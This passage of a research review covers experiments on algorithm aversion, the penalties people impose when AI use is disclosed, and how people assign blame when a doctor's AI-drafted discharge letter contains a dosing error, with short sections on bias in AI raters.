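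The same failure felt worse after AI use, which looks like the pattern the argument predicts. But participants rated their own imagined choice, not someone else's error. Kornowicz and colleagues told participants what their own colleagues did, deliberately left out what those colleagues approved of, and did not measure moral objection. Regret is also reasonable if you think the analyst would have written a better report, and one participant gave roughly that reason.

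An unusual choice can also cause extra regret when no moral question is involved. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports two preregistered studies, with 684 participants in total, that reproduced the classic finding that people regret a bad outcome more when it follows a break from routine. If unusualness explains much of the AI effect, the effect should shrink as AI becomes routine at work, though moral objection would not necessarily fade.

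### A direct test

There seems to be no published experiment that measures people's moral objection to AI, then shows them the same error made with and without AI, and asks separately about seriousness, blame and future reliability. The moralization studies measured only the moral objection.

Such an experiment could use the discharge letters. Some weeks beforehand, researchers would ask participants whether it is wrong for AI to draft letters to patients' doctors, using the clarified version of the question about safety and benefits. They would hide this question among others on different topics. They would also ask participants how many letters in every 1,000 they expect to contain a wrong dose when AI drafts them, and when a junior doctor does. That would measure moral objection to the AI's use separately from doubt about its accuracy.

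Participants would then read one of three stories, assigned at random. In each, a senior doctor signs a letter without reading it, the letter gives double the correct dose, and the patient bleeds. The draft comes from AI, a junior doctor, or an outside typing firm the hospital has just hired. The typing firm is included to detect reactions to anything new or impersonal. In every story, the hospital has tested the arrangement and found 20 wrong doses in 1,000 letters, so participants would have no reason to think one source less reliable than another.

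Finally, they would rate how serious the error was, divide the blame, and predict how many of the next 1,000 letters from the same source would have a wrong dose. A sensible prediction is about 21. An objector who predicts 80 after reading about AI and 25 after reading about a junior doctor has misjudged reliability by a measurable amount. Half the participants should make the prediction first, because people who have just assigned heavy blame may adjust their other answers to match.

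| Result | Likeliest explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Objectors and non-objectors judge the AI version more harshly by the same amount | Algorithm aversion, or assumptions the story failed to rule out |
| Harsher judgements of the AI version track doubt about its accuracy, and objection adds nothing | Practical doubt |
| Objectors judge the AI version more harshly than non-objectors with the same doubts | Moral objection |
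| Objectors assign more blame but give the same ratings of seriousness and the same predictions | Moral objection that affects blame alone |

Comparing objectors with non-objectors requires many participants. Suppose the AI label makes objectors harsher by half a standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. Researchers would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold if half were objectors, and about 1,400 if only one in ten were. It would be cheaper to screen a large group first and invite back equal numbers of objectors and non-objectors.

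Adjusting statistically for doubt is also tricky. If moral objection creates some of the doubt, as Liu and Ditto's essays suggest it can, comparing people with equal doubts removes part of the effect researchers are looking for. If researchers don't adjust, they may attribute the effect of ordinary doubt to objection. They could publish both results, which would often give a range for the true effect.

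Researchers could also have half the participants read an essay arguing that patients are owed letters written by a person, with no mention of mistakes, while the rest read about something unrelated. If participants were assigned at random, any extra harshness towards the AI letter among those who read the argument would come from the essay and not from an existing distrust of computers. The essay would probably shift people's views only a little, so a null result would not show that strong, long-held objections have no effect.

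## Identical mistakes by people and by algorithms

Psychologists have compared people's reactions to human and algorithmic mistakes for more than a decade. The main studies did not measure whether participants thought using the algorithm was wrong, so they cannot directly test the effect of moral objection. They still show how large the difference in reaction is, what makes it grow or shrink, and how much of it other causes can explain.

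### Betting on a forecaster

The research begins with *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term. In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read the details of real past applicants and predicted how well each had performed, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

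The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned how accurate each was. Another saw how accurate the model's predictions were, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

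In the three studies that used this task, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. In two other studies, which asked participants to rank American states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were 90% to 97% larger. Yet in all four studies that compared the groups, people who had seen the model's results chose the model less often than people who had not. Seeing a human's results did not make people similarly less likely to choose the human.

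If about half of all participants chose the model, a rough estimate from the published test statistics is that seeing both sets of results cut its share by around 40 percentage points in the first study and 15 in the larger airline study. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both had watched the model do better. Among these people, the drop persisted in three of the four studies and was small enough to be chance in the fourth. The pattern also held when participants chose between the model and a stranger's predictions, so vanity is not the whole explanation either.

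In the first study, people who had seen no results guessed that the model would be within five percentiles of the true value 47% of the time, and people who had watched it guessed 28%. The true figure was about 18%, so watching the model err made people's estimates of it more accurate. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own estimated 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, yet most of them still bet on themselves. They gave these estimates after choosing, which may have influenced them, but it looks as though people can have a fair idea of which source is better and still pick the worse one. A hospital with an accurate count of errors could also choose the worse source.

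### Rating the same mistake

Choosing a forecaster is different from judging an error, since someone might think an algorithm's mistake is no worse than a person's and still prefer to deal with a person. Dietvorst and colleagues also did not show people identical errors, since the model's were smaller.

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, kept the errors identical and randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm had made them, in two studies with 1,199 American participants. In one scenario, officials tested a college's admissions process by mixing the files of 30 students who had failed to graduate into a batch of 100. The reviewer was supposed to pick out those 30 and missed 16. In the other, a manufacturer put 30 faulty loudspeakers into a batch of 100, and the inspector missed 12.

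The researchers also varied whether a person or an algorithm was the usual method. They said the usual method had done the job for ten years, was used by 85% of the industry, and was essential to keeping things running. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continued use of the method, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Participants then recommended a person or an algorithm for the future.

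| Scenario | Usual method | Rating when a person erred | Rating when an algorithm erred | Still recommended the person who erred | Still recommended the algorithm that erred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions | People | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | People | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithms | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

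When people were the usual method, participants rated the algorithm's mistake 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations higher, a fairly large effect by psychologists' standards. When algorithms were the usual method, the gap was below 0.3. Recommendations changed much more. The preference for the erring person over the erring algorithm disappeared in the admissions scenario and reversed in the loudspeaker one.

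The averaged rating mixes how serious participants found the mistake with the reliability estimate, because concern about continued use is partly a forecast of future mistakes. The researchers combined the two answers because they were correlated (0.80 and 0.74), but the correlation may also mean that people find them hard to separate. We can't tell from the average whether participants thought 16 missed files were worse when an algorithm missed them, or only expected the algorithm to go on missing files.

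The description of the usual method also gave people reasons to prefer it. Ten years of service and wide adoption are some evidence that a method works, and replacing something essential is expensive. Tariq and colleagues accept that sticking with the usual method might be rational for these reasons. If so, people may also judge algorithms harshly in ordinary life partly because they guess that the human has a longer track record, as is true in most jobs.

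### Milder reactions and reversals

People sometimes excuse a machine because they think the outcome was outside its control. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, told 541 Americans about a patient who died after brain surgery or a saver who was robbed and then lost in court, with either a human or an AI as the surgeon or jury. Participants thought the AI had less control over the outcome, which raised their ratings of its fairness by 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They also thought it had performed less consistently, which lowered their ratings by 0.10. Overall they rated the AI 0.44 points less fair, so excusing the machine made very little difference, and most of the gap came from something other than these two beliefs. The comparison was a little unfair to the AI, because the story described the human surgeon as a Harvard-trained veteran and gave the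 robot no credentials.

Studies of discrimination have produced contradictory results. Tariq and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bigman and others reporting that discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found the opposite. They showed 179 people ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay, and said the predictions came from a credit analyst or a statistical model. In every version, four of the ten predictions were wrong. The errors fell evenly on men and women in the unbiased version, and all on women who had repaid in the biased version.

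Before the first error, participants rated the analyst and the model about the same. Afterwards they rated the model 0.34 to 0.40 standard deviations lower on accuracy, fairness and whether they would trust it in real life. When the first error was biased, accuracy ratings fell 0.71 standard deviations more for the model than for the analyst. When it was unbiased, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but with only about 45 people in each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Two participants who saw the analyst wrongly reject every woman who had repaid called the analyst fair, while several who saw the model do the same complained of sexism.

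The size of the errors also matters. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports that in two forecasting experiments at MIT, the aversion disappeared as the AI's error shrank or the human's grew. It adds that the AI put participants off when it did worse than they expected a human to do, but not when it only did worse than they had expected of the AI. That is a sensible standard if the expectation about humans is right. These findings also fit the rough estimates from the original studies, where seeing the results reduced support for the model less when it was nearly twice as accurate as people than when it was only slightly better. But those studies used different tasks and different kinds of participants, so the comparison is loose.

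In other settings, people follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) calls this algorithm appreciation and credits the finding to Logg and colleagues (2019). It is compatible with algorithm aversion, since people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model's results were also more confident in the model than in the human. The same person can therefore begin with appreciation and lose it after an error. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. If that holds for error judgements, a panel of senior doctors could judge AI errors more harshly than the public samples in most experiments.

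Several meta-analyses have pooled studies to estimate the average difference in how people respond to AI and to humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers responded less favourably to AI by 0.21 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging a human would give a better rating than one judging AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. They think the resistance is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), in *Psychological Bulletin*, covered more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. It found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment.

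These analyses pool general reactions to AI, so they don't show how much worse, on average, an identical mistake looks when a machine makes it. They do suggest that people could react differently to an AI discharge letter than to an AI stock forecast, since patients may feel that a letter about them calls for personal treatment.

### Taking advice and paying for help

Two 2026 studies measured what people did rather than what they thought of an error. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Cadets gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

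Cadets and the public both changed their answers about equally often whether the advice came from an AI or a person, so the label alone had little effect. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer following AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI's advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets had more training with AI, but they were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice against 52%. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference in switching.

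The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and calls this algorithm aversion. That reading is doubtful because the number of trials equals the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in about half of them, so a rate of 45% is close to the maximum possible. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

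In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each diagram it got right. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

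Someone who took the demonstration at face value and cared only about average winnings would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids were low throughout and fell by only 6 cents from the best version of the tool to the worst, rather than 20. So people undervalued the good version and hardly distinguished it from the bad one, which is a different fault from overreacting to each mistake. However, participants had to write their own instructions in the paid round, and may reasonably have doubted that they would match the demonstration. The experiment had no human assistant for comparison, so we can't tell whether the same failures by a person would have lowered the bids by less.

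### Apologies and the repair of trust

An institution that keeps using a tool after a mistake has to win back some trust. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of chatbot apology people prefer. The 162 participants chose between pairs of apologies for three mistakes: a biased career suggestion, a wrong reservation time, and a citation to an article that did not exist. They generally preferred an apology that explained the mistake. For the biased suggestion, they preferred one that acknowledged hurt feelings. They had no clear favourite for the invented citation, although they considered that mistake serious.

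*Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small study with 37 participants, found that people thought AI agents were more intelligent and likeable when the agents accepted blame than when they shifted it to others. But Ashktorab and colleagues cite work by Kim and Song in which human-like agents restored trust better by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents did better by blaming circumstances.

All these results compare one AI apology with another, so they cannot show whether a human expert's apology works better. They also measure how people felt about the apology, which is a poor guide to how often the tool will make mistakes. An explanation can be useful evidence if it identifies a cause that someone can check and fix. But a chatbot can produce a convincing but false explanation, and the study's participants could not check.

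### When the judge is an AI

A hospital might have a language model do some of this judging, for example by ranking incident reports. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) asked GPT-4 to combine two predictions into one. They gave it each source's error from the previous round and, in some versions, labeled each source as a human or a machine-learning system.

GPT-4 gave predictions labelled "human" about 1.5 percentage points less weight than unlabelled ones, while the "machine learning" label made almost no difference. The researchers also report that GPT-4 penalised human errors more than algorithmic ones, but their figures support this much less well than the first finding. In the version where both sources made large errors, each extra unit of error reduced the weight on a human source by 0.289 points and on a machine source by 0.301, which is practically the same.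 GPT-4 therefore gave human predictions slightly less weight whatever their record. Newer models may behave differently, and a difference of 1.5 points would rarely change a decision, but an institution using a model this way could check for one by swapping the labels on a sample of reports.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a review in which Burton and colleagues identify five causes of algorithm aversion: false expectations, lack of control, a poor fit with how people think, lack of incentives, and different ideas of what is rational. Moral objection is not among them, although Dietvorst and colleagues point out that a writer raised ethical worries about algorithms as early as 1979.

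People do expect too much of machines. Participants in the larger airline study who had seen no results guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. It is less clear whether disappointment causes the harsh reaction. In a second experiment by Jones-Jang and Park, 599 people imagined either losing a court case or failing a job interview, after reading that their chance of success was 97% or 50%. When the stated chance was 50%, they rated human and AI decision-makers about equally fair. When it was 97%, they rated the AI as less fair, while their view of the human barely changed. That supports the disappointment theory. The MIT experiments count against it, because an AI that fell short of expectations did not put people off. So does the diagram study, in which failures on easy diagrams, which ought to be more surprising, lowered bids by only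 a cent or two more than failures on hard ones.

A related idea is that people want a chance at a perfect forecast. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti in which people preferred a forecaster with a better chance of being exactly right, even at the risk of some very bad forecasts. Human forecasters are more erratic, so they can seem more likely to be exactly right. But this can't explain all of the original result. Among participants in the larger airline study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

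Unfamiliarity has the best experimental support, since Tariq and colleagues randomly assigned it. Describing the algorithm as the usual method cut the gap in ratings by 60% in the admissions scenario and by about two-thirds in the loudspeaker one. Kornowicz and colleagues found that a firm's habits changed how much people regretted using AI, which fits this explanation. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, much of the extra harshness should fade as AI becomes routine, even if nobody's moral views change.

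Many people also believe that machines do not learn from their mistakes. Participants in the 2015 studies thought humans were better at this, rating the comparison between 3.7 and 3.9 on a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant the human was much better. Mok and colleagues cite research in which people accepted algorithms more readily after seeing them improve. This belief is a reason to expect more mistakes from the algorithm in the future, but not to judge its last mistake as more serious. The averaged ratings from Tariq and colleagues cannot show whether participants reasoned that way.

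The case for moral objection as an explanation is indirect and mostly weak. People who think it wrong for software to decide on loans should refuse to trust the model from the start, but participants in the loan study were about as willing to trust the model as the analyst until they saw an error. The sample was small, though, so a few firm objectors could have gone unnoticed.

The loudspeaker scenario is a better test. Presumably hardly anyone thinks it immoral for software to check loudspeakers, but some people do think applicants deserve a human reader. If moral objection caused most of the harshness, the gap should have been much wider for admissions. When people were the usual method, the gap was 0.78 points for admissions and 0.69 for loudspeakers, and relative to the spread of answers it was slightly wider for loudspeakers. So most of the harshness in these ratings probably has some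 other cause.

Moral reasons could more easily explain the recommendations. When algorithms were the usual method, 31% of participants stood by the loudspeaker algorithm after its mistakes and 19% stood by the admissions algorithm. The admissions algorithm had missed a larger share of cases, which is a good reason to trust it less, but the human admissions officer had missed the same share, and 18% stood by the officer, compared with 7% for the human loudspeaker inspector. Some participants may have felt that a college owes its applicants a human decision, and others may have thought that people are better at judging people, but the researchers did not ask about these reasons.

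## Lower marks for the same work when AI use is disclosed

People also give lower marks to work that contains no mistake once they learn that its author used AI. Suppose hospital B sends out a discharge letter with every dose right and a note saying that the doctor drafted it with AI. If a family doctor thinks less of the letter, or of the colleague who signed it, because of that note, this is a disclosure penalty. Unlike algorithm aversion, this penalty doesn't require an error, and it can apply to the person as well as the work. Members of a hospital inquiry might therefore think less of a doctor for using AI before they look at her mistake.

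### A penalty for the author but not the code

In the working paper *Research*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code. The researchers told each engineer that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI help. Çıtak (2025) gives the fullest figures in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*. Reviewers who thought the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower than the other reviewers did (6.18 against 6.80 on an 11-point scale). The two groups' ratings of the code itself differed by only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance.

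The drop was 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. In HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, co-author Phyliss Jia Gai says that men who used AI kept the same competence rating, which doesn't fit the published 0.41-point drop. The difference between the sexes is less certain than the overall penalty. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that if the penalty were equal for men and women, chance would still produce a gap this large about 9% of the time.

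Acar and colleagues say the penalty was also worse for older workers, but the experiment varied only the author's gender. The evidence on age comes from a separate survey of 919 engineers, in which those aged 32 or over expected managers to think slightly less of them for using AI (1.96 on a seven-point scale, against 1.77 for younger engineers). The survey measured engineers' expectations, so it doesn't show how reviewers treat older engineers.

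Almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who did not use the company's AI assistant. They rated authors who had used AI 0.90 points lower, while the ratings from reviewers who used the assistant did not differ significantly. Men who did not use it marked down women who did the most, by 1.79 points.

### Laziness, pay and trust

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, with more than 4,400 participants, on what people think of colleagues who use AI. In the first, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool at work, and those in the AI group expected others to find them lazier and less competent (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*).

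The second experiment confirmed this expectation. 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a coworker, or no help, and rated the AI users lazier, less competent and less independent than the other two groups. The 384 descriptions varied the employee's age, gender and occupation, but none of these changed the penalty. This is evidence against the idea that women or older workers are generally penalized more, though women could still face a larger penalty in a male-dominated field such as software.

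In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used AI often preferred candidates who did.

The penalty disappeared in part of the fourth experiment, in which 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who did not use AI themselves were more likely to think the candidates who used it were lazy, and thought them a worse fit, especially for the manual task. For the digital task, where AI could clearly help, participants rated candidates who used AI slightly better suited than those who did not, so people take into account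 whether AI suits the task.

The penalty can also reduce pay. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Penalization Effect*, asked 303 people to imagine hiring a graphic designer for a job that the designer expected to take an hour. Participants offered $47 on average, but $33 if they had agreed to the designer's request to use AI. Across 11 studies with 3,846 participants, including two in which gig workers received real money, people paid AI users less, even when the researchers held the quality of the work constant. Participants thought the AI users deserved less credit.

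In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) measured trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants (Ober 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed AI use 20% less. Trust fell even when people were told that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked the output.

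### Creative writing

The largest set of experiments concerns fiction and poetry. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments in which 27,491 participants read writing samples and were told that a person, an AI model, or a person with AI help had written them. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that the samples came from ChatGPT and that ratings fell by 6.2% on average when the label mentioned AI. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty.

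In a 2023 preprint, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, the same researchers had reported no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories, but they withdrew it in June 2024. The later paper's sample is large enough to leave little doubt about the average penalty, but its experiments also ended in June 2024, and readers have seen far more AI writing since.

Novamag's *The authenticity penalty* attributes 0.292 of a total 0.327 drop in ratings to readers finding the work less authentic, and the rest was small enough to be due to chance. This does not prove that lost authenticity caused the lower ratings, because the researchers measured how authentic the writing seemed and did not assign it at random. Readers who liked a poem less may have called it inauthentic for that reason.

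### What people hold against the author

The results leave at least four explanations, and only some of them are moral.

Readers may infer from the disclosure that the author made less effort. Calling someone lazy is a moral criticism of their character, but the critic need not think AI use is wrong in itself. Saved effort can't fully explain the criticism, since Reif and colleagues found that people thought better of employees who got help from other sources than of those who used AI. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that people gave less help to colleagues they thought depended on AI, which suggests that the criticism has practical effects.

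Inauthenticity matters most where readers expect a writer's own voice. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT. It was either a work email or a social media post, and it was written by JT alone, by JT with AI help, or by AI. Trust in JT as the author of the post averaged 5.59 out of 7 when he wrote it alone, 4.80 when AI helped and 4.15 when AI wrote it. For the email, the averages were 5.53, 5.38 and 4.11, and the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. When participants explained their reactions, 13.0% of the coded comments called the message inauthentic or insincere, and only 1.9% mentioned laziness. A complaint about insincerity is moral when someone passes off a feeling as their own. In fiction it may be closer to a matter of taste, and in a discharge letter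 it should hardly arise, because people read the letter for information such as doses rather than for the doctor's feelings.

Readers may also suspect dishonesty, which is a moral charge. The evidence on this compares people who admit to using AI with people who hide it. Schilke told Ober that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study by Zoe Purcell and colleagues in which 477 British adults rated the acceptability of both open and secret use of AI communication tools. Open use averaged 3.41 out of 5 and secret use 2.72. But when 765 Americans each rated only one of the two, the averages were 56.87 and 53.62 out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance.

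People therefore seem to care about secrecy mainly when something draws their attention to it, such as a direct comparison or somebody getting caught. Purcell's data date from 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the acceptability ratings may be out of date. Suspected dishonesty cannot explain why trust falls when users volunteer that they used AI, unless people hear the disclosure as a confession. The penalty gives users a reason not to disclose, which affects what institutions know about AI use.

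The last explanation is that reviewers are making a fair inference about skill. Suppose half the engineers at a company are skilled. Working alone, skilled engineers write sound code 90% of the time and the others 30% of the time. With AI, everyone writes sound code 90% of the time. If an engineer working alone writes sound code, a reviewer should think there is a 75% chance that the engineer is skilled. If the engineer used AI, the chance stays at 50%, because skilled and unskilled engineers are equally likely to write sound code with AI. Even without any moral view of AI use, the reviewer would rightly rate the engineer who used it lower while rating the code the same, as in the experiment with 1,026 engineers.

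That inference doesn't explain why reviewers who used the AI assistant themselves imposed no penalty, since they should have known best how much it could do. Nor does it explain why women lost more than men, if they really did, unless reviewers already expected less of women. Fortune (2026) reports a similar pattern for two identical résumés, one from "Emily" and one from "James", that reviewers knew had been written with AI help. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question whether they could trust Emily than James, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. But no résumés without AI help were included for comparison, so reviewers may have judged the woman more harshly whatever tools she used.

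Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy, meaning whether people see the conduct as proper by the group's standards. Legitimacy comes closest to moral objection, but someone can think using AI breaks workplace customs without thinking it wrong in itself. None of these experiments appears to have measured moral objection separately, so they cannot show how much of the penalty comes from it.

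### Familiarity and the missing penalty at Microsoft

If the penalty comes from unfamiliarity, it should disappear where nearly everyone uses AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. A short note above each piece stated whether its author had used AI, and a label gave the author's rank as junior or senior.

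The AI note lowered competence ratings by 0.034 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The uncertainty range included drops of up to 0.13, less than half the earlier experiment's 9% penalty, which would be about 0.28 on the same scale. The junior label lowered competence ratings by 0.178, so a label could affect the engineers' judgement.

Some participants may have missed the AI label. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they had noticed it, but 28 of 238 written comments on the AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code. The participants also worked for a company that sells AI coding tools, where disapproval of AI use may be less common or riskier to express than elsewhere.

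Other evidence on familiarity is mixed. Schilke and Reimann found that the loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), 1,030 people rated advertisements for invented family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did. The effect was stronger among younger participants, who might be expected to know AI better, and it hardly depended on the doctor's age or gender. But because the comparison doctors advertised never using AI, the gap may partly reflect a preference for doctors who avoid it.

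The difference between users and non-users of AI also has two possible causes. People may stop minding AI use once they know the tools, or people who object to AI on moral grounds may refuse to use it. The experiment by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues suggests that moral objections do keep some people from using AI, since people who had moralised it used it less even when it would have benefited them. The penalty would appear mostly among non-users under either explanation. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving a random half of non-users several months of practice with a tool and then measuring the penalty again.

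Wording and context also affect the penalty. In *Penalizing Transparency* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 1,970 people rated the same human-written news article, with or without a line saying that AI tools had assisted. Disclosure lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points out of 7, and the drop did not differ significantly by the author's race or gender. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) varied how much detail news readers got about AI use and concluded that not every disclosure lowers trust.

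### AI systems as raters

Institutions increasingly use AI to screen applications and review documents, so a disclosure may affect a program's assessment before a person sees the work. Cheong and colleagues also gave the article to two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lowered their ratings by 0.112 and 0.133 points when the article disclosed AI help. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors above Asian authors and Qwen rated women above men. These differences mostly disappeared when AI help was disclosed.

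Newer models seem to accept AI help but mark papers down when AI replaces the researchers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI, and changed only that statement. Six AI reviewers rated the papers from 0 to 10. Disclosing help with writing, coding or research feedback made no significant difference to the ratings. All six gave ratings 0.22 to 4.12 points lower when the statement said that AI had done all the work. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors checked each step. In a simulated conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, the significant penalties for agent use led reviewers to reject 8 to 18 percentage points more of the papers they had accepted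 than they would have by simply reviewing them again.

Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who doubts an AI's experiments should examine the code and data rather than mark the paper down, just as a reviewer would not mark it down because a master's student had collected the data. That is persuasive when the reviewer can check the work. But a family doctor who receives a discharge letter usually can't see the hospital's notes, so knowing how the letter was drafted may help her judge how far to trust the doses. The harshest penalty may have a simpler cause. It went to the statement that AI did everything, which was the only one disclosing AI use that left out the authors' promise to take responsibility for the content.

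### From sound work to errors

Most of these experiments asked people to judge sound work, or an author they knew very little about. They are only indirect evidence that people judge errors more harshly when AI was used, and the strength of that evidence depends on why people penalize disclosed AI use.

| Reason for the lower marks | What it implies when the work contains an error |
| --- | --- |
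| The author was lazy | More blame, because a lazy author probably did not check |
| The work is not in the author's own voice | Nothing clear about a wrong dose |
| The author hid the AI use | More blame for an author who concealed it, but not for one who disclosed it |
| The work reveals less about the author's skill | A milder view of the author's skill |
| The AI deserves part of the credit | Less blame for the author, if the AI also takes part of the blame |

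The skill explanation predicts the opposite effect for faulty work. With the invented figures above, an engineer who writes faulty code alone has only a 12.5% chance of being skilled. If the engineer used AI, the chance stays at 50%, because the fault no longer distinguishes good engineers from bad ones. A reviewer who reasoned only this way would mark AI users down for sound work but go easier on their mistakes. Credit may work similarly. Kim and colleagues found that people gave AI users less credit, and they cite research in which observers held AI-assisted workers less responsible for what they produced.

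The Microsoft experiment comes closest to a test, because three of its four pieces of code contained bugs that earlier researchers had planted. On those three, the AI note lowered competence ratings by 0.018 standard deviations and raised ratings of the code by 0.019, both negligible differences. But the reviewers had to find the bugs themselves and may have missed some. They also rated each piece of code as a whole, without knowing of any harm it had caused, whereas a hospital inquiry starts from a known mistake and an injured patient.

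## Who is blamed when a person using AI makes a mistake

Four parties could share the blame for hospital B's letter: the doctor who signed it, the hospital that bought the software, the company that sold it and, if people think software can be at fault, the software itself. An inquiry would have to divide the blame among them even if none of its members had a moral view of AI. To tell whether disapproval of AI changed the division, we need to know how people normally divide blame.

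### The path model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out the path model, which describes the questions people settle on the way to blaming someone and the order in which they usually settle them:

1. Did something happen that broke a norm? A patient received twice the right dose.
2. Did a person or group cause it? If nobody did, people may be angry or sad, but they have no one to blame.
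3. Did that person do it on purpose?
4. If so, what were the reasons? Good reasons can justify the act, and selfish ones make it worse.
5. If not, should the person have prevented it, and could the person have done so? Malle and colleagues call these obligation and capacity. Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being able to stop it.

People blame someone for an accident only if they think that person had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it. They usually consider obligation first, because a person's job often makes the duty clear right away, while finding out what the person knew and could do takes longer. Capacity can also affect obligation, since someone who knows about a risk may acquire a duty to guard against it.

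The model explains why many people would judge the doctor in hospital B more harshly. Both doctors had a duty to get the dose right, but exhaustion reduced the capacity of the doctor in hospital A to do so. Judges reason in much the same way when they sanction lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented, because a lawyer has a duty to check each citation and can do it in minutes.

Malle and colleagues also separate judging an event from judging a person. People can call an act wrong without giving a reason, but others expect them to explain why they blame someone. Malle and colleagues mention a woman in an earlier study who had a moral problem with sex between men but said she didn't blame the men for it.

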